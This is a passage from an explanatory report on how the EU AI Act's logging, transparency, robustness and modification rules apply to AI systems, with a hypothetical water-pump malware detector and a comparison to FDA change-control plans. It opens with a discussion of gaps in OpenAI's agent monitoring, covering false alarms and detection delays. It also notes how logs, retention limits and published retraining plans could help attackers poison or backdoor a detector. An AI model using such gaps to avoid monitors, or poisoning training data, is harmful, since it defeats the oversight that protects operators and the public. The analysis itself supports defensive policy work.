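OpenAI's report gives no false positive rate either. If the monitor checked 50,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raised a serious alert on 0.1% of them, staff would receive 50 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours, and staff might well develop alert fatigue. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be five false alerts a day, which would take two and a half hours to review.

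OpenAI plans to use tripwires and automated probes to check regularly that its controls work. It could test the whole response in the same way, by staging forbidden behaviour without warning the on-call staff and measuring the time from the first forbidden action to the pause. The current 30-minute target is measured only from when the monitor finds something, so a team could meet it even if the monitor took days to detect an attack.

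## The EU AI Act's duties on logging, transparency and change

OpenAI decided for itself which of its agents' records to keep and when to read them. The European Union's AI Act will require logging, transparency and monitoring for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It also restricts how far a provider (the company that develops a system) can change the system after showing that it complies, which could slow repairs.

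The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

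### Would a malware detector count as high-risk?

An AI system that defends against cyberattacks would usually not count as high-risk under the Act, even in a power station. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page says that a system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts staff to malware is not high-risk.

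On the same page, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns or power loads does count as high-risk, but another anomaly detector does not, because a human operator checks its findings. The distinction between the two is hard to see. The examples come from draft guidelines, on which the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

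Suppose, however, that a water company's detector inspects the computers that control its pumps and automatically disconnects any that seem infected. A false alarm could then cut off the water supply. The detector would probably be high-risk, because it does more than cybersecurity and, under the Omnibus, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. Its provider could avoid the high-risk rules by having the detector alert staff instead, but the response to real attacks would then be slower.

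Ordinary spam filters and malware detectors therefore fall outside these rules. The models behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

### The four duties

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, so the pump detector's provider would have to decide what to record. The logs should at least show which version of the model made each decision, or nobody could tell from them when the detector's behaviour changed. Article 12 does not mention activations, reasoning traces or any other record of a system's internal state.

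Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for some attacks. If an attacker tests a backdoor in January and uses it in September, the January logs may already have been deleted.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances that could affect them. They must describe features that help explain outputs only "where applicable", so a provider need not supply feature attributions. Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, not to show explanations to the public. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it exempts critical infrastructure.

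Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, addresses the attacks in the earlier cases most directly. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. DroidEvolver, the malware detector that trained on its own wrong predictions, had this kind of problem.

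A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under that law, a high-risk AI system that meets the law's security requirements already counts as complying with that part of Article 15, and the Omnibus repeats the rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the provider would still have to deal with feedback loops.

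Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after sale and to check that it still complies. This is the closest the Act comes to the "observe again" step of the loop. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

### Changing a system after its assessment

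Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. The result applies to the system as it was at that point. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

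CERRE lists retraining, new input or output filters, replacement guardrails and different safety thresholds among the changes that may alter a system's risks. Defenders made many of these changes in the earlier cases. Routine retraining is hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a company retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The system has the same purpose and kind of data, but it may no longer treat applicants as it did when the provider assessed it.

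Two things ease the conflict with rapid repair. For critical infrastructure, providers do the assessment themselves, so they do not have to wait for an outside body. CERRE points out that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

A provider that discovers its system no longer complies with the Act must correct it immediately. But the correction may need an assessment, during which attackers can keep using the uncorrected weakness.

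The Act's treatment of older systems also discourages change. If a provider puts a system on the market before the rules apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider might therefore put off a redesign that would make an older system more secure.

### Monthly retraining under the exception

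Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

A monthly update may not qualify as continuing to learn. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting", whereas the pump detector's engineers would retrain it and decide whether to release each version. The general definition of a substantial modification should still lead to the same result, because it also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

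The provider could therefore write a plan that fixes the sources of training data, the type of model, the tests for each version and the limits on its errors. On a plain reading of the Act, the main possibilities are:

| Change to the pump detector | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on the same kind of files, within the plan's error limits | No new assessment |
| A new threshold within a range stated in the plan | No new assessment |
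| A retrained version that disconnects healthy computers more often than the plan allows | The provider must withhold it or assess it |
| An unplanned switch to a different type of model | New assessment if the switch affects compliance |
| A new power to shut down the pumps themselves | New assessment |

The limits need to refer to the version the provider originally assessed. Suppose that version misses 8% of malware, and the plan lets each monthly update miss up to one percentage point more than the one before. After twelve months the detector could miss 20%, even though every update had passed.

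Attackers pose a harder problem, because the most important repairs are often for attacks that nobody foresaw. A provider can plan how its engineers will retrain and test the detector without knowing what next year's malware will look like. It could also plan for emergency rules by stating who may write them, what the rules may block and when they expire. But if a new attack hides in a part of the pump controller that the detector has never inspected, the repair may go beyond the plan.

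The plan could also help an attacker poison the detector's training data, because Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to include changes determined in advance. An attacker who obtains a copy of the instructions might learn how often the detector retrains and on what sort of data.

### The FDA's plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The table lists the plan's three parts and shows how each would apply to the pump detector.

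| Part of the plan | What it must contain | Equivalent for the pump detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Monthly retraining on newly labelled files |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release each update | Sources of files, error limits, and steps for release and rollback |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | More malware caught, against the risk of poisoning or of disconnecting healthy computers |

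If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan does not cover a change in the device's intended use or an update that fails the agreed tests. Other changes may need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's system is more developed than the EU's. The FDA tells manufacturers what to put in a plan and reviews it before the device goes on sale. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and a critical infrastructure provider will assess its own plan.

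Medical plans deal well with changes in patients or equipment, but they are an imperfect model for security because tumours, unlike attackers, do not deliberately change to avoid detection. A plan for a malware detector would also need tests by an adaptive attacker, ideally repeated after each update.

A plan for one system can also leave out its effects on others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risks before surgery and another uses those estimates to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients and falls within its plan. The second system then receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. An update to the pump detector could cause the same problem if another program used its scores to rank alarms.

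### What engineers of certified systems say

Aircraft and railway engineers have long proved that software is safe before it enters service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, examines how to do this for machine learning. It explains that, unlike ordinary software, a trained model gets its behaviour largely from data rather than from written instructions. Retraining can therefore change what a system does without anyone editing its code.

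Delseny and colleagues considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, a restriction they called a reasonable first step, and they left out cybersecurity. They therefore did not explain how to certify a detector that retrains every month while under attack.

They did discuss explainability, including treating a missing explanation as an alarm, but thought this would be hard in practice. One difficulty is that methods such as SHAP produce values for every input, so a developer would have to decide which explanations are poor enough to treat as missing. Fidel and colleagues' image detector used a similar idea, but it looked for unusual explanations rather than missing ones.

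*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) addresses systems that change. Kapusta, Jin and their co-authors work for the US Department of Defense and two of its research partners. Under their proposed framework, developers make explicit claims about a system and support each one with evidence. The claims remain valid only while somebody keeps monitoring the system, retests it periodically and controls which version is in use.

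They also warn against dividing this work between teams that don't talk to each other. Security testers might look for ordinary software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could approve it without noticing that a manipulated image would make it move dangerously. The pump detector carries a similar risk, because its security team would mainly worry about missed malware and the water engineers about false alarms.

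### Evidence that the Act does not require

None of the four articles requires a provider to prove that its explanations or logs reduce the number of successful attacks. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning and manipulated inputs, but it sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence. Article 12 sets no deadline for reading logs, so a provider could comply and still respond as late as OpenAI did in July 2026.

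There is a reasonable case for leaving such details out of the law. A limit that suits a pump detector would make little sense for recruitment software, and tests that are difficult in 2026 may be easy by 2028. The details fit more naturally in harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

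Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Standards bodies were still developing the standards on 27 November 2026, when the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how they do this work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. If no standard for Article 15 is ready by 2 December 2027, the pump detector's provider will have to decide for itself which attacks to test and how many its detector must stop.
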